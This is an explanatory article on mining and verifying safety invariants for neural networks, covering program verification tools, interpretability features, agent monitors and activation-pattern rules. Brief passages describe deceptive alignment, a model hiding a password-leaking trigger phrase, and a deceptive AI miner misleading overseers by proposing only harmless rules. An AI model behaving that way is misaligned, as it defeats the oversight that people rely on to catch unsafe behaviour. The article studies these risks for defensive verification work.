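# Mining Candidate Safety Invariants from a Neural Network's Internal Representations

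## What a safety invariant is, and how one is guessed and checked

A safety invariant is a condition that always holds while a system runs and that rules out some unsafe behaviour. The idea comes from program verification, which tries to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. For example, if a programmer can show that an array index never leaves the bounds of its array, one kind of crash cannot happen, whatever the user types. Neural networks come without such conditions because engineers fit them to examples, often with no written specification, and nobody records what the finished network should maintain. In several lines of research, people therefore read the numbers inside a network as it runs, guess conditions that those numbers satisfy, and then try to prove the guesses. The guessing is usually called "mining", and a guess that nobody has yet verified is a "candidate".

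### A program with two variables

A program small enough to check by hand illustrates the basic terms. It has two whole-number variables, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step replaces x with x + y and leaves y unchanged. If something bad happens when x exceeds 10, then "x never exceeds 10" is a safety property, a statement that some unwanted state or output never occurs.

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach. For a network that turns one input into one output, the counterpart is a condition that holds for every input in a stated domain. This program only reaches the state x = 0, y = 0, so "x = 0" is an invariant, and the safety property follows from it. Observing a thousand steps doesn't rule out a violation at step 1,001, so the standard way to prove an invariant is induction, which means showing that the condition holds at the start and that no step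 can break it. The second part fails here because we can assume only that x = 0. The program never reaches x = 0, y = 5, but that state satisfies the assumption, and one step later x is 5.

The program never reaches x = 0, y = 5, but the condition "x = 0" doesn't exclude that state. The stronger condition "x = 0 and y = 0" does, and it passes the check, because a step from any state that satisfies it sets x to 0 + 0 and leaves y at 0. It is therefore an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and still holds after any step from any state that satisfies it. Every inductive invariant is an invariant, but some invariants, such as "x = 0", are not inductive.

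A state like x = 0, y = 5, which satisfies the condition but can break it in one step, is a counterexample to induction. It doesn't show whether the condition is false or only too weak to be proved by induction on its own. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example of two true conditions that are each too weak alone. The variables x and y start at 1, and each step replaces both with their sum. "y ≥ 1" fails from x = −1, y = 1, and "x ≥ 0" fails because y might be a large negative number. Together the two conditions are inductive, but testing each one separately would reject both.

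### Guessing and checking

In *ICE*, Garg, Löding and colleagues call the search for inductive invariants "the hardest aspect of program verification". Checking a proposed invariant is much easier, because it only requires showing that the condition holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that the safety property follows from it. The field has therefore split the work between a guesser, which may use any method, and a checker, which is usually built on a solver. A solver is a program that, if it finishes, either proves a statement or returns a case that breaks it.

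Daikon is the best-known tool of the older kind, and it guesses invariants by observing a program as it runs. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how the tool records the values of the program's variables at the entry and exit of each procedure and checks them against 75 kinds of condition, such as "this value is constant" or "this list is sorted". It reports the conditions that held on every run, except those that could easily have held by chance. For a small class that implements a stack, Daikon reported that no element of the stack was ever null (Java's marker for "no object"). The class itself did not require this, and it held only because the test suite never pushed a null.

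Daikon's output is therefore a list of candidates. In *Integrating Daikon and ESC/Java*, Nimmer and Ernst passed that list to ESC/Java, a checker that analyses program text without running it. Ernst and colleagues report that ESC/Java could prove over 95% of the candidates on the Java programs tried.

Houdini, described in Flanagan and Leino (2000), *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, starts from the program text and does not need to run the program. It adds many stock guesses to the program as annotations, such as that every object reference is non-null, or that an integer variable is less than, equal to or greater than another variable or a constant such as −1, 0 or 1. Many of these guesses are wrong and some contradict each other, but this does no harm because ESC/Java checks the annotated program and Houdini deletes the guesses it refutes. The cycle repeats until ESC/Java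 refutes no more guesses, since deleting one can undermine others that relied on it. The remaining guesses are the largest subset that the checker accepts, and Flanagan and Leino note that this subset is unique.

The result of this procedure depends on the initial pool of candidates, as the two-variable program shows. If the pool contains x = 0, y = 0, x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the starting state refutes y > 0. The other three survive because the checker may assume all of them at once when it examines a step. If y = 0 is left out of the pool, the step from x = 0, y = 5 refutes x = 0, the step from x = 0, y = −5 refutes x ≥ 0, and no candidates remain. Both x = 0 and x ≥ 0 are true of every state the program reaches, but the checker can't prove either from this pool without y = 0.

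Instead of deleting conditions, ICE (for examples, counter-examples and implications) uses two programs, a learner that proposes conditions and a teacher that checks them. If a proposal wrongly excludes a starting state, the teacher returns that state as one the condition must include. If it admits an unsafe state, the teacher returns that state as one to exclude. The hard case is a proposal that passes both of these checks but isn't preserved by every step of the program. Suppose the learner proposes "x = 0", and the teacher finds the step from x = 0, y = 5 to x = 5, y = 5. The next proposal could exclude the state before the step or include the state after it. The teacher can't determine which is right, and according to Garg and colleagues many earlier methods simply picked one. A wrong choice can rule out every valid invariant. Here, the program would go on from x = 5, y = 5 to x = 10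 and x = 15, so any inductive condition that includes x = 5, y = 5 also includes an unsafe state.

The ICE teacher returns the pair itself and requires any condition that includes the earlier state to include the later one too. The learner can either include the later state or exclude the earlier one. If the set of possible conditions is finite, a learner that respects all the data so far never repeats a proposal, so it will eventually find a correct condition if the set contains one.

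The guesser in this scheme does not have to be reliable. *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples* (Garg, Neider and colleagues) uses a statistical learner as the guesser, and recent systems use large language models, which can produce fluent but wrong answers. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a variable *a* starts at 0 and moves up or down by one on each of *m* passes through a loop. The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. The language model's first candidates were true but too weak. When told only that they were too weak, it offered "*a* lies between −*m* and *m*" as the invariant, which fails for the same reason that "x = 0" does. If *a* = *m*, one more step up breaks it. After feedback identified the exact faulty inference, the model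 supplied the missing bound on the loop counter. The full system solved 445 of 460 test programs.

*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that a similar pairing solved all 133 problems in a standard set, while an earlier system based on reinforcement learning solved 92. It attributes the gain mainly to the choice of language model. The reason to trust an accepted invariant is still that a solver proved it.

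The results are therefore only as trustworthy as the checker, which must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. ESC/Java is not sound. Flanagan and Leino state that its designers let it miss some errors to keep it simple, so a condition that survives Houdini has passed ESC/Java's checks but has not been proved. They also describe a danger of unchecked assumptions. Houdini sometimes has to guess conditions for library code that it cannot analyse. If it guessed both "the result is negative" and "the result is not negative" for one library routine, nothing would refute either. ESC/Java would then treat the routine as never returning and would not check any code after the call. They avoid this by guessing only conditions that are consistent with each other.

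A condition can be sound without being useful. For example, "0 = 0" is an inductive invariant of every program, but it doesn't help prove anything about the program. *Quokka* (2025), another system that takes its guesses from a language model, therefore tests both whether a candidate is valid and whether it helps prove the target property.

### The parts of a network

Applying this method to neural networks requires names for the things a condition could be about. A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. A ReLU neuron is on if its activation is above zero and off if it equals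 zero. An activation pattern is a list of which neurons are on and which are off.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two output scores. The network picks the class with the larger score. The neurons in the first hidden layer compute ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*a* + *b*). For the input (1, −1), the first hidden layer's activations are (2, 0), the second's are (1, 0), and the scores are 1 and −1, so the network picks the first class. The pair (2, 0) is a point in the first hidden layer's representation space, which is the space of that layer's activation vectors. This space has two dimensions here and thousands in a large language model.

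In networks of that size, a single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in representation space that they take to stand for a concept. They have several tools for finding features, each with a known weakness.

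A probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, trained to predict a property from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It can be trained without a list of concepts chosen in advance, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it extracts may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular behaviour, though it may cover only part of the computation that produces that behaviour.

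### Four claims under one name

Papers on networks use "invariant" for at least four different claims. The same evidence can sink one of them and leave another untouched.

Some invariants are rules about a single pass through the network, in which a postcondition must hold whenever a precondition does. In the toy network, the rule "if the first neuron of the first hidden layer is on and the second is off, the output is the first class" holds for every possible input. The precondition means that *a* − *b* is positive and *a* + *b* is not. The next layer then outputs half of *a* − *b* from one neuron and zero from the other, so the first score is positive and the second is negative. The support of a rule is the number or share of inputs that satisfy its precondition, in this case a quarter of the input plane. A counterexample is an input in the stated domain that satisfies the precondition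 but not the postcondition. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule, and no amount of agreement on test data can prove it.

"Invariant" keeps its original meaning, a condition that persists over time, in systems that move from state to state. A network steering a vehicle is one example, since each output changes the next input. Refuting the claim that a condition is invariant requires a violating state that the system can reach from its start. The further claim that the condition is inductive is easier to refute, because it fails if even one step leads from a state that satisfies the condition to one that violates it, whether or not the system can reach the first state. If a solver finds such a step, the proof fails, but the condition may still hold in every reachable state, as with "x = 0".

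Daikon reports a weaker kind of invariant, a regularity observed on data. The statement "this held on all the runs" can be false only if the recording was wrong. It is useful because it suggests that the pattern will continue, which fresh data can refute. For networks too large to verify, Gopinath and colleagues propose a statistical version, in which the postcondition holds with at least some stated probability among inputs that satisfy the precondition. Refuting a claim of 99% takes a failure rate clearly above 1%, rather than a single counterexample, on new inputs from the distribution the claim was about. The claim does not cover inputs from elsewhere, including those that an attacker has chosen.

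A condition can also hold because someone enforces it. Adding a feature's direction to a layer's activations, or subtracting it, can change what a language model does, and software can apply such edits during every run to keep the activations inside an approved region. The resulting constraint describes the edited system. The original network's constant violations do not refute it, since they are the reason for the edit. An input does refute it if the edit fails to keep the activations in the region. A more damaging refutation is an input on which the constraint holds but the unwanted output still appears. Barez and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that an edit along that direction would not change.

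## The argument for looking inside the model

Researchers can mine candidates from what a model does without reading a single activation. The argument for looking inside it as well has four premises:

1. Learned models lack written specifications.
2. Their internals contain features in which people could state a specification.
3. Interpretability tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, can find those features.
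4. A sound checker makes an unreliable miner harmless.

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active whenever a user asks how to build a weapon. No one knows how to define such a request as a condition on strings of text, but a rule might use the feature instead. A miner could propose the rule "if this feature is active, the model refuses", and a solver could search for an input that breaks it.

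### Learned models lack written specifications

A sorting routine has an obvious specification, that the output contains the same items as the input, in order, but engineers who train a translation system have only examples of good translations. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) divide building trustworthy software into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge it needs, writing the specification, writing code that meets the specification, and proving that it does. They note that machine learning already beats people at discovery but leaves the result in a form that nobody can read. They want people to keep writing the specification, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing.

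Formal specifications arguably exist for much of what matters, but they may not be written in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to state formally that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, and researchers have turned traffic laws into logical formulas. But a rule such as "never collide" is about cars, while a driving network may receive camera pixels and put out steering commands, so something has to connect the two.

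Dalrymple and colleagues make that connection explicit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification, and a verifier. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" if the verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but where feasible it should include too many possible futures rather than too few, so that a guarantee covering all of them also covers the real one.

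The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. People can often state the safety property for a whole system, but they can't state what the network inside it must maintain for that property to hold. Similarly, in the two-variable program, a person supplied "x never exceeds 10", but the proof also needed "y = 0".

Mining can fill that gap, but it can't determine what the network should do. A mined condition describes what the network does, so if training has produced an unsafe network, accurate mining will describe unsafe behaviour.

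### Features as a vocabulary

Features are attractive because they might let people state conditions in terms of concepts instead of pixels or characters. A solver could prove "whenever feature A is active, feature B is active" without anyone understanding how the two are linked. But the proof would be about two quantities in the network, and would matter for safety only if someone had correctly identified what A and B stand for.

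Tegmark and Omohundro would rather not verify the network itself. They would use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm it has learned, rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code, and verify the code. They expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They argue that replacing the network need not reduce performance. Neural networks are good at learning because small, continuous adjustments can improve them, whereas a search through possible programs has to try separate alternatives. Once training has finished, the network is only one of several ways to run the algorithm it found. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives what he calls a toy example, an extracted addition program with a proof that it works for all numbers.

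The argument assumes there is a compact algorithm to extract. There is one for addition, but a language model's handling of tone or plausibility may consist of many partial patterns that overlap in the same activations. In that case, a faithful program could be as hard to read as the network.

A more modest proposal is to keep the network and seek guarantees about parts of it on bounded domains, such as a guarantee that a particular subcircuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on any input in a stated set. Engineers would first find the mechanism behind a behaviour and search the domain for inputs where either one occurs without the other. They would then change the mechanism and prove that the change removes the behaviour throughout the domain and damages nothing else there. They would not try to prove that a model will never produce harmful output, because no foreseeable verifier could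 cover the full range of inputs to a large language model. Similarly, software engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely.

The weak point is the choice of domain. The domain has to be small enough for a solver to cover but still include the inputs people worry about, and an attacker can choose an input outside it.

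### Rules mined from behaviour alone

Features are unnecessary if rules about observable behaviour are good enough. Two recent systems mine such rules for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions.

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written safety rules and revises them using traces, which are records of an agent's sessions that people have labeled safe or unsafe. The rules combine predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single event, such as whether a command deletes files. A typical rule blocks destructive commands unless they target temporary files.

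AutoSpec runs the current rules on the traces and collects the mistakes. A missed unsafe session is a counterexample to the claim "if no rule fires, the session is safe", and a false alarm is a counterexample to the claim "if a rule fires, the session is unsafe". A logic-learning program then looks for the simplest combination of predicates that holds in the missed sessions but not in the false alarms. AutoSpec uses those predicates to edit the rules and keeps the best edit if it improves the overall score. In the worked example, the starting rule flags every network call. AutoSpec first adds an exception for package managers, the tools that install software, because the rule had flagged nine harmless scripts that used them. It then adds a new rule to catch a script that read a password file and contacted an outside server by a route the original rule didn't cover.

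Ma and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that write and run code and 0.93 for simulated household robots, compared with 0.70 and 0.49 for the experts' original rules. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged sessions that were unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe sessions that the rules flagged.

These headline figures probably overstate how well the rules work on new sessions. The paper describes them as results on held-out traces, but the household counts add up to all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, and the same two scores appear at the end of the run on the refinement data. In the coding test, AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe traces and the rival methods' figures imply 38, so the methods don't seem to have been compared on the same test set. The researchers also generated the safe coding traces by prompting a language model to avoid triggering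 security predicates, which may have made safe and unsafe sessions easier to separate.

In a separate, more informative experiment, Ma and colleagues evolved rules on 70% of the tasks and tested them on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household robots. On the household tasks, the rules missed one unsafe session in nine, and one alarm in five was false. This accuracy is still useful for a set of rules that people can read and edit.

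*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to predict when an agent is heading for an unsafe state. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose the predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and ProbGuard represents each state as a list of yes-or-no answers to them. It counts how often one state follows another. With the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, the next state had the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that those missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A monitor uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will never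 reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

ProbGuard monitors the condition that no unsafe state ever occurs, which is an invariant in the original sense. It estimates how likely the condition is to hold but doesn't prove that it holds.

For a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, the share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07% when the monitor added a warning to the prompt, but task completion also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.60% and task completion to 10.42%. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated self-driving system. At the most lenient threshold, it raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. The longest warning they report, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe scenario, so it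 is poor evidence that the method can predict unsafe behavior.

The method includes a theorem about how much data is needed to estimate the chain. Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per scenario or task, but their own analysis requires 185 to 1,016 for the driving tests and 530 to about 100,000 for the household ones. They acknowledge that they were testing usefulness, not certifying the models. Even with enough data, the theorem covers only errors in estimating the chain. If the experts leave out a predicate that matters, the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

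The two systems are evidence that safety rules don't have to be about features. Rules about behaviour can work when the danger shows up in recorded events, such as a deleted file or an unattended stove. But both depend on a vocabulary that people wrote by hand. AutoSpec had 16 to 24 predicates in each domain, and Ma and colleagues point out that the remaining mistakes show where someone should add another. Features might supply that missing vocabulary, which is a weaker but more plausible claim than the original premise.

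### What internals could add, and what they require

Behavioural mining can't distinguish between two models that act identically in every recorded session. If one of them would leak passwords on seeing a certain phrase, and the phrase never appears in the traces, the mined rules will be the same for both. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour, such as training on human feedback and having testers attack the model, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different goals.

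The two models' internals may differ even where their behaviour doesn't. That helps only if the difference shows up in something the miner examines, and a feature that responds to one secret phrase may not activate on any of the available data. A solver that analyses the weights could in principle still find the phrase. Internals may also give earlier warning, because software can read activations before the model has chosen an action.

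Looking inside a model requires much more access than observing its behavior. AutoSpec needs logs of the agent's actions along with people's labels, and ProbGuard needs only a sequence of observed states. To mine features, researchers have to record activations while the model runs. A solver needs the weights themselves, and enforcing a condition by editing activations requires changing the computation as it happens. A company that rents a model over the internet normally gets only its outputs, so the developer would have to do the work or give an auditor access. A proof about the weights also stops applying when the developer replaces the model, whereas a rule about deleting files still makes sense, even if its error rate changes.

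Another way to use proofs doesn't require looking inside the model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest requiring an AI system to prove that each action it recommends is safe. People can check the proof even if the system is opaque. The approach works only when someone can specify which effects of an action are safe.

### Whether the tools can find the features

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is the best-known sceptic within the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that the team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out",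 and that he sees no realistic world in which interpretability provides the robust guarantees some people want.

He still thinks the tools have uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including probes and steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour), and designing new ones only after those have failed. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) draws on work by the AI company Anthropic on whether one of its models could detect that it was being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that safety needs a portfolio of measures.

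Someone who wants to mine invariants can accept most of this. A rule about one feature on a bounded domain doesn't require anyone to understand the rest of the model. Whether an incomplete feature does any harm depends on where it appears in the rule.

Suppose the weapons feature is active on most requests for weapons but misses some. If the model answers any of the missed requests, the rule "if the feature is inactive, the output contains no weapon instructions" is false, and a solver that covers the domain would return one of those requests as a counterexample. The rule "if the feature is active, the model refuses" could still be true and provable, because the missed requests never satisfy its precondition, so the solver would not reveal them.

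The first rule also requires someone to define "weapon instructions" in terms the solver can use. A list of forbidden words is easy to check but crude. A second feature meant to detect dangerous output could replace the list, but like the first feature, it might miss cases. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and this is one way that could happen.

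Nanda's alternative is to use the probe as an alarm, measure how often it is wrong, and combine it with other safeguards. This approach takes fewer resources and already works on large models, but it provides no guarantee against inputs designed to evade it, which is the main reason to want a proof.

### Whether a sound checker makes the miner harmless

The last premise has the best support, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the code and its proof, but never the program that checks the proof. They point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker takes only 300 lines of Python. However capable the AI is, it can't make a false theorem pass a correct checker.

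Even an unreliable source of guesses can be very valuable, because a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to reject it, while a right one can greatly shorten the search for a proof. Suppose that each step of a proof offers two choices. A blind search for a 40-step proof may have to try about a trillion sequences. If someone supplies the right halfway point, two 20-step searches have to try only about two million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro use this arithmetic to argue for splitting proofs into smaller goals, and a mined invariant can serve as a halfway point.

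Checking a candidate invariant can take a long time. Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that safety methods based on specifying correct behaviour face fundamental limits, not just practical ones. It reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. NP-complete problems can still often be solved in practice. Checking whether a formula of propositional logic can be true is also NP-complete, yet engineers have routinely used solvers for that problem to check chip designs for decades. But a solver that runs out of time leaves a candidate neither proved nor refuted, and a miner that produces thousands of hard candidates could use up all the time available for checking.

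Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because a computer has only finitely many states. This is right in principle, but in practice people know only that they haven't found a proof, and a true condition can fail the obvious test, as "x = 0" did.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he adds, software could hardly obtain models and starting data accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection to proposals that involve biology, because scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute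 for work on AI safety.

In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that the known laws of physics cover all ordinary human experience, that engineers already have formal models of their fields, and that people can design systems with verification in mind. Another participant responded that a programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but that it is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. That proof would need a description of every system the program might touch. When a commenter pressed Omohundro on whether he meant to prove that an AI system itself behaves safely, he said that his focus was on protecting infrastructure, for instance by making sure that cryptographic keys can't leak.

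The two sides nearly agree on that narrower goal. Dickson's objection is also much weaker against conditions on a network's internals. The weights completely describe the network as a mathematical function, so a claim such as "this neuron is off for every input in this range" needs no theory of biology. The difficulty returns when someone wants to infer from the neuron being off that nobody will get hurt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model for that step.

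A sound checker also can't detect what the miner leaves out. A miner might produce ten thousand rules about punctuation and none about weapons, and all of them could pass. A deceptive AI system doing the mining could therefore mislead people without faking a proof, by proposing only true rules about harmless features. People can guard against this as Quokka does, by also testing whether each candidate helps prove the safety property they care about.

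## Rules over which neurons are on or off

The simplest way to state a mined rule is in terms of the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on or off. Recording the pattern requires no probe or sparse autoencoder, and nobody has to decide what any neuron represents. Gopinath and colleagues compare a pattern to a path through a program. A program's behavior depends on which branches it takes, and each ReLU neuron is a kind of branch because it is either on or off.

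A pattern σ marks some neurons as on, marks others as off and leaves the rest free. An input X satisfies the pattern, written σ(X), if N(X) > 0 for every neuron N marked on and N(X) = 0 for every neuron marked off. If F(X) is the network's output and P is the postcondition, a rule has the form

for every X, σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X)).

A person chooses P, for example "the first class gets the higher score", and the miner looks for a σ that makes the rule true.

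### Mining with a decision tree

The miner runs the network on a set of inputs, records which neurons in one layer are on, and labels each input by whether P holds. It then trains a decision tree, a classifier that sorts inputs through a series of tests. Each test checks whether a particular neuron is on, so each path from the top of the tree to an end point is an activation pattern. The miner discards a path if any input in the data follows it but violates P. It ranks the remaining "pure" paths by support and can pass each to a solver.

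The toy network is small enough to do this by hand. Call the first hidden layer's neurons p = ReLU(*a* − *b*) and q = ReLU(*a* + *b*). The second layer computes r = ReLU(0.5p − 0.2q) and s = ReLU(−0.5p + 0.1q), and the two scores are r − s and s − r. The network therefore picks class 1 when r is larger than s. Gopinath and colleagues use five sample inputs:

| Input (*a*, *b*) | p | q | Scores | Class 1? |
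|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | 0.5, −0.5 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | 0.3, −0.3 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 (off) | 1 (on) | −0.1, 0.1 | no |
| (4, 3) | 1 (on) | 7 (on) | −0.2, 0.2 | no |
| (1, −1) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | 1, −1 | yes |

Suppose the tree first splits on whether p is on. Only (0, 1) takes the "off" branch. On the other branch, splitting on q separates (0, −1) and (1, −1), which are both class 1, from (1, 0) and (4, 3), which have different classes. The miner drops the mixed path and keeps "p on and q off implies class 1", the rule in the paper. This rule has a support of two inputs and, as shown earlier, is true for every input.

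The result depends on the order of the tests. If the tree tests q first, both inputs with q off are class 1, so that path is already pure and the candidate is "q off implies class 1". On these five inputs, testing q first also scores better on the standard measures of how well a test separates the labels. But the candidate is false, because at (−1, 0) both p and q are off, both scores are zero, and class 1 doesn't win.

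A missing sample can cause the same problem. Without (4, 3), every remaining input with p on is class 1, so the tree stops after one split and produces the rule "p on implies class 1" with a support of three. This rule fits all the remaining data and is shorter than the true one. A solver could refute it by returning (4, 3) as a counterexample.

### Repairing a refuted rule

When a solver refutes a pattern, Gopinath and colleagues try to strengthen it in two steps. They first find the inputs in the data that satisfy the pattern, then add any neuron in the layer that has the same state on all of them. For "p on implies class 1", those inputs are (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Neuron q is on for one and off for the other two, so this step adds nothing.

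The second step picks one of the supporting inputs and copies the state of every neuron in the layer. Whether the method recovers the true rule depends on which input it picks. Copying (0, −1) or (1, −1) gives "p on and q off", and the solver proves the repaired rule. Copying (1, 0) gives "p on and q on", which (4, 3) refutes again, and the method then discards the candidate.

They also mention adding each counterexample to the data and retraining the tree, a repair that follows the guess-and-check loop more closely. Here that would restore the original table. They object that this could take a lot of computation, since a large network might need many rounds and each round calls the solver.

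Neither repair overcomes the limits of on/off patterns in the first layer. When p and q are both on, the network picks class 1 only if q is less than 2.5 times p, and these patterns don't record that ratio. In the second layer, the pattern "r on and s off" holds for exactly the inputs that the network puts in class 1. It covers about 44% of the input plane, compared with a quarter for "p on and q off". But Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too close to the output, because a pattern there may simply be equivalent to the network's output.

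### Relaxing the pattern of a single input

A miner can start with the on/off pattern of one input, rather than learn from many, and remove conditions until removing more would make the rule false. This method relies on a theorem about patterns that constrain every neuron feeding into a constrained neuron, directly or through other layers. By this theorem, the inputs that satisfy such a pattern form a convex region, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

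The proof goes layer by layer. A first-layer neuron computes W·X + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, where W and b are fixed. It is on when W·X + b > 0 and off when W·X + b ≤ 0. Once those states are fixed, each first-layer neuron outputs either its weighted sum or zero, so the next layer receives weighted sums of the original inputs and the same argument applies to it. The whole pattern reduces to a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can handle efficiently.

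Without closure, the region can consist of several pieces. In the toy network, r and s are both off at (2, 1) and at (−1, 0), but s is on at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. A pattern on a deeper layer is convex in that layer's representation space, but in the input space it is a union of convex regions, possibly very many.

The relaxation method starts with the on/off state of every neuron for one input that satisfies P. If the solver finds that this pattern doesn't guarantee P, the method adds P as a further condition and stops. Otherwise, it drops the conditions on whole layers, starting from the last, until the remaining conditions no longer guarantee P. It then restores the conditions on the last layer it dropped and tries to remove them one neuron at a time.

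For the input (1, −1), the method starts with the pattern p on, q off, r on, s off. It can drop the conditions on the second layer because the states of p and q already guarantee class 1. Dropping the condition on p fails at (−1, 0), and dropping the condition on q fails at (4, 3), so the method keeps both and returns "p on and q off". For the input (1, 0), dropping the second layer's conditions fails, and the method returns "p on, q on and r on". Together, the two rules cover every input in class 1.

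Each rule is minimal in that the method can't free another neuron without breaking it. It may not be the rule with the fewest conditions, because finding that rule could require checking every possible pattern, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The greedy search makes at most n + m solver calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the size of the largest layer. The main drawback is low support, since a rule built around one input may apply only to that input and a few near-copies. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also mine single layers with trees. They used trees on a network that steers drones away from collisions, and tried both methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits.

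### Thresholds, and what the prover proves

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the tree method into a tool that also allows thresholds, such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02". Thresholds can separate inputs that have the same on/off pattern. In the toy data, the rule "p on and q at most 4 implies class 1" covers (1, 0) but not (4, 3), and it fits all five samples. The rule is still false, because the input (2, 1.5) gives p = 0.5 and q = 3.5, but the network picks class 2.

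Prophecy can mine rules for different postconditions, such as the network's answer being correct or being wrong, and it tests the rules on separate data. In a handwritten-digit example, an on/off rule for the digit 2 had no exceptions among the training images. On test images, it covered 18% of the relevant cases, and about 5% of its matches were exceptions. A threshold rule for the digit 5 had no exceptions on the test images and covered 78% of the relevant cases.

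To prove the rule with the highest support, Prophecy first finds the smallest and largest value of each input and each neuron in the layer, over the data points that satisfy the rule. It then uses the solver to search for a counterexample within those ranges. If the solver finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of a single data point and tries again. If that fails too, it also fixes the input. This last attempt must succeed because it checks only an input for which the postcondition is already known to hold.

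Even a success in the first round does not prove the rule in general. For example, the false candidate "p on implies class 1", mined without (4, 3), has three supporting inputs, which put p between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 1. Everywhere in that box q is less than 2.5 times p, so the solver would find no counterexample and the proof would succeed. But it would only show that the rule holds inside the box, and (4, 3) lies outside it.

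### Patterns for a whole class

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses activation patterns to replace the usual specification for image classifiers. That specification requires the network to give the same answer for every image close to a reference image. "Close" normally means that no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng and colleagues call this specification "data as specification" and object that it covers almost nothing except the reference images.

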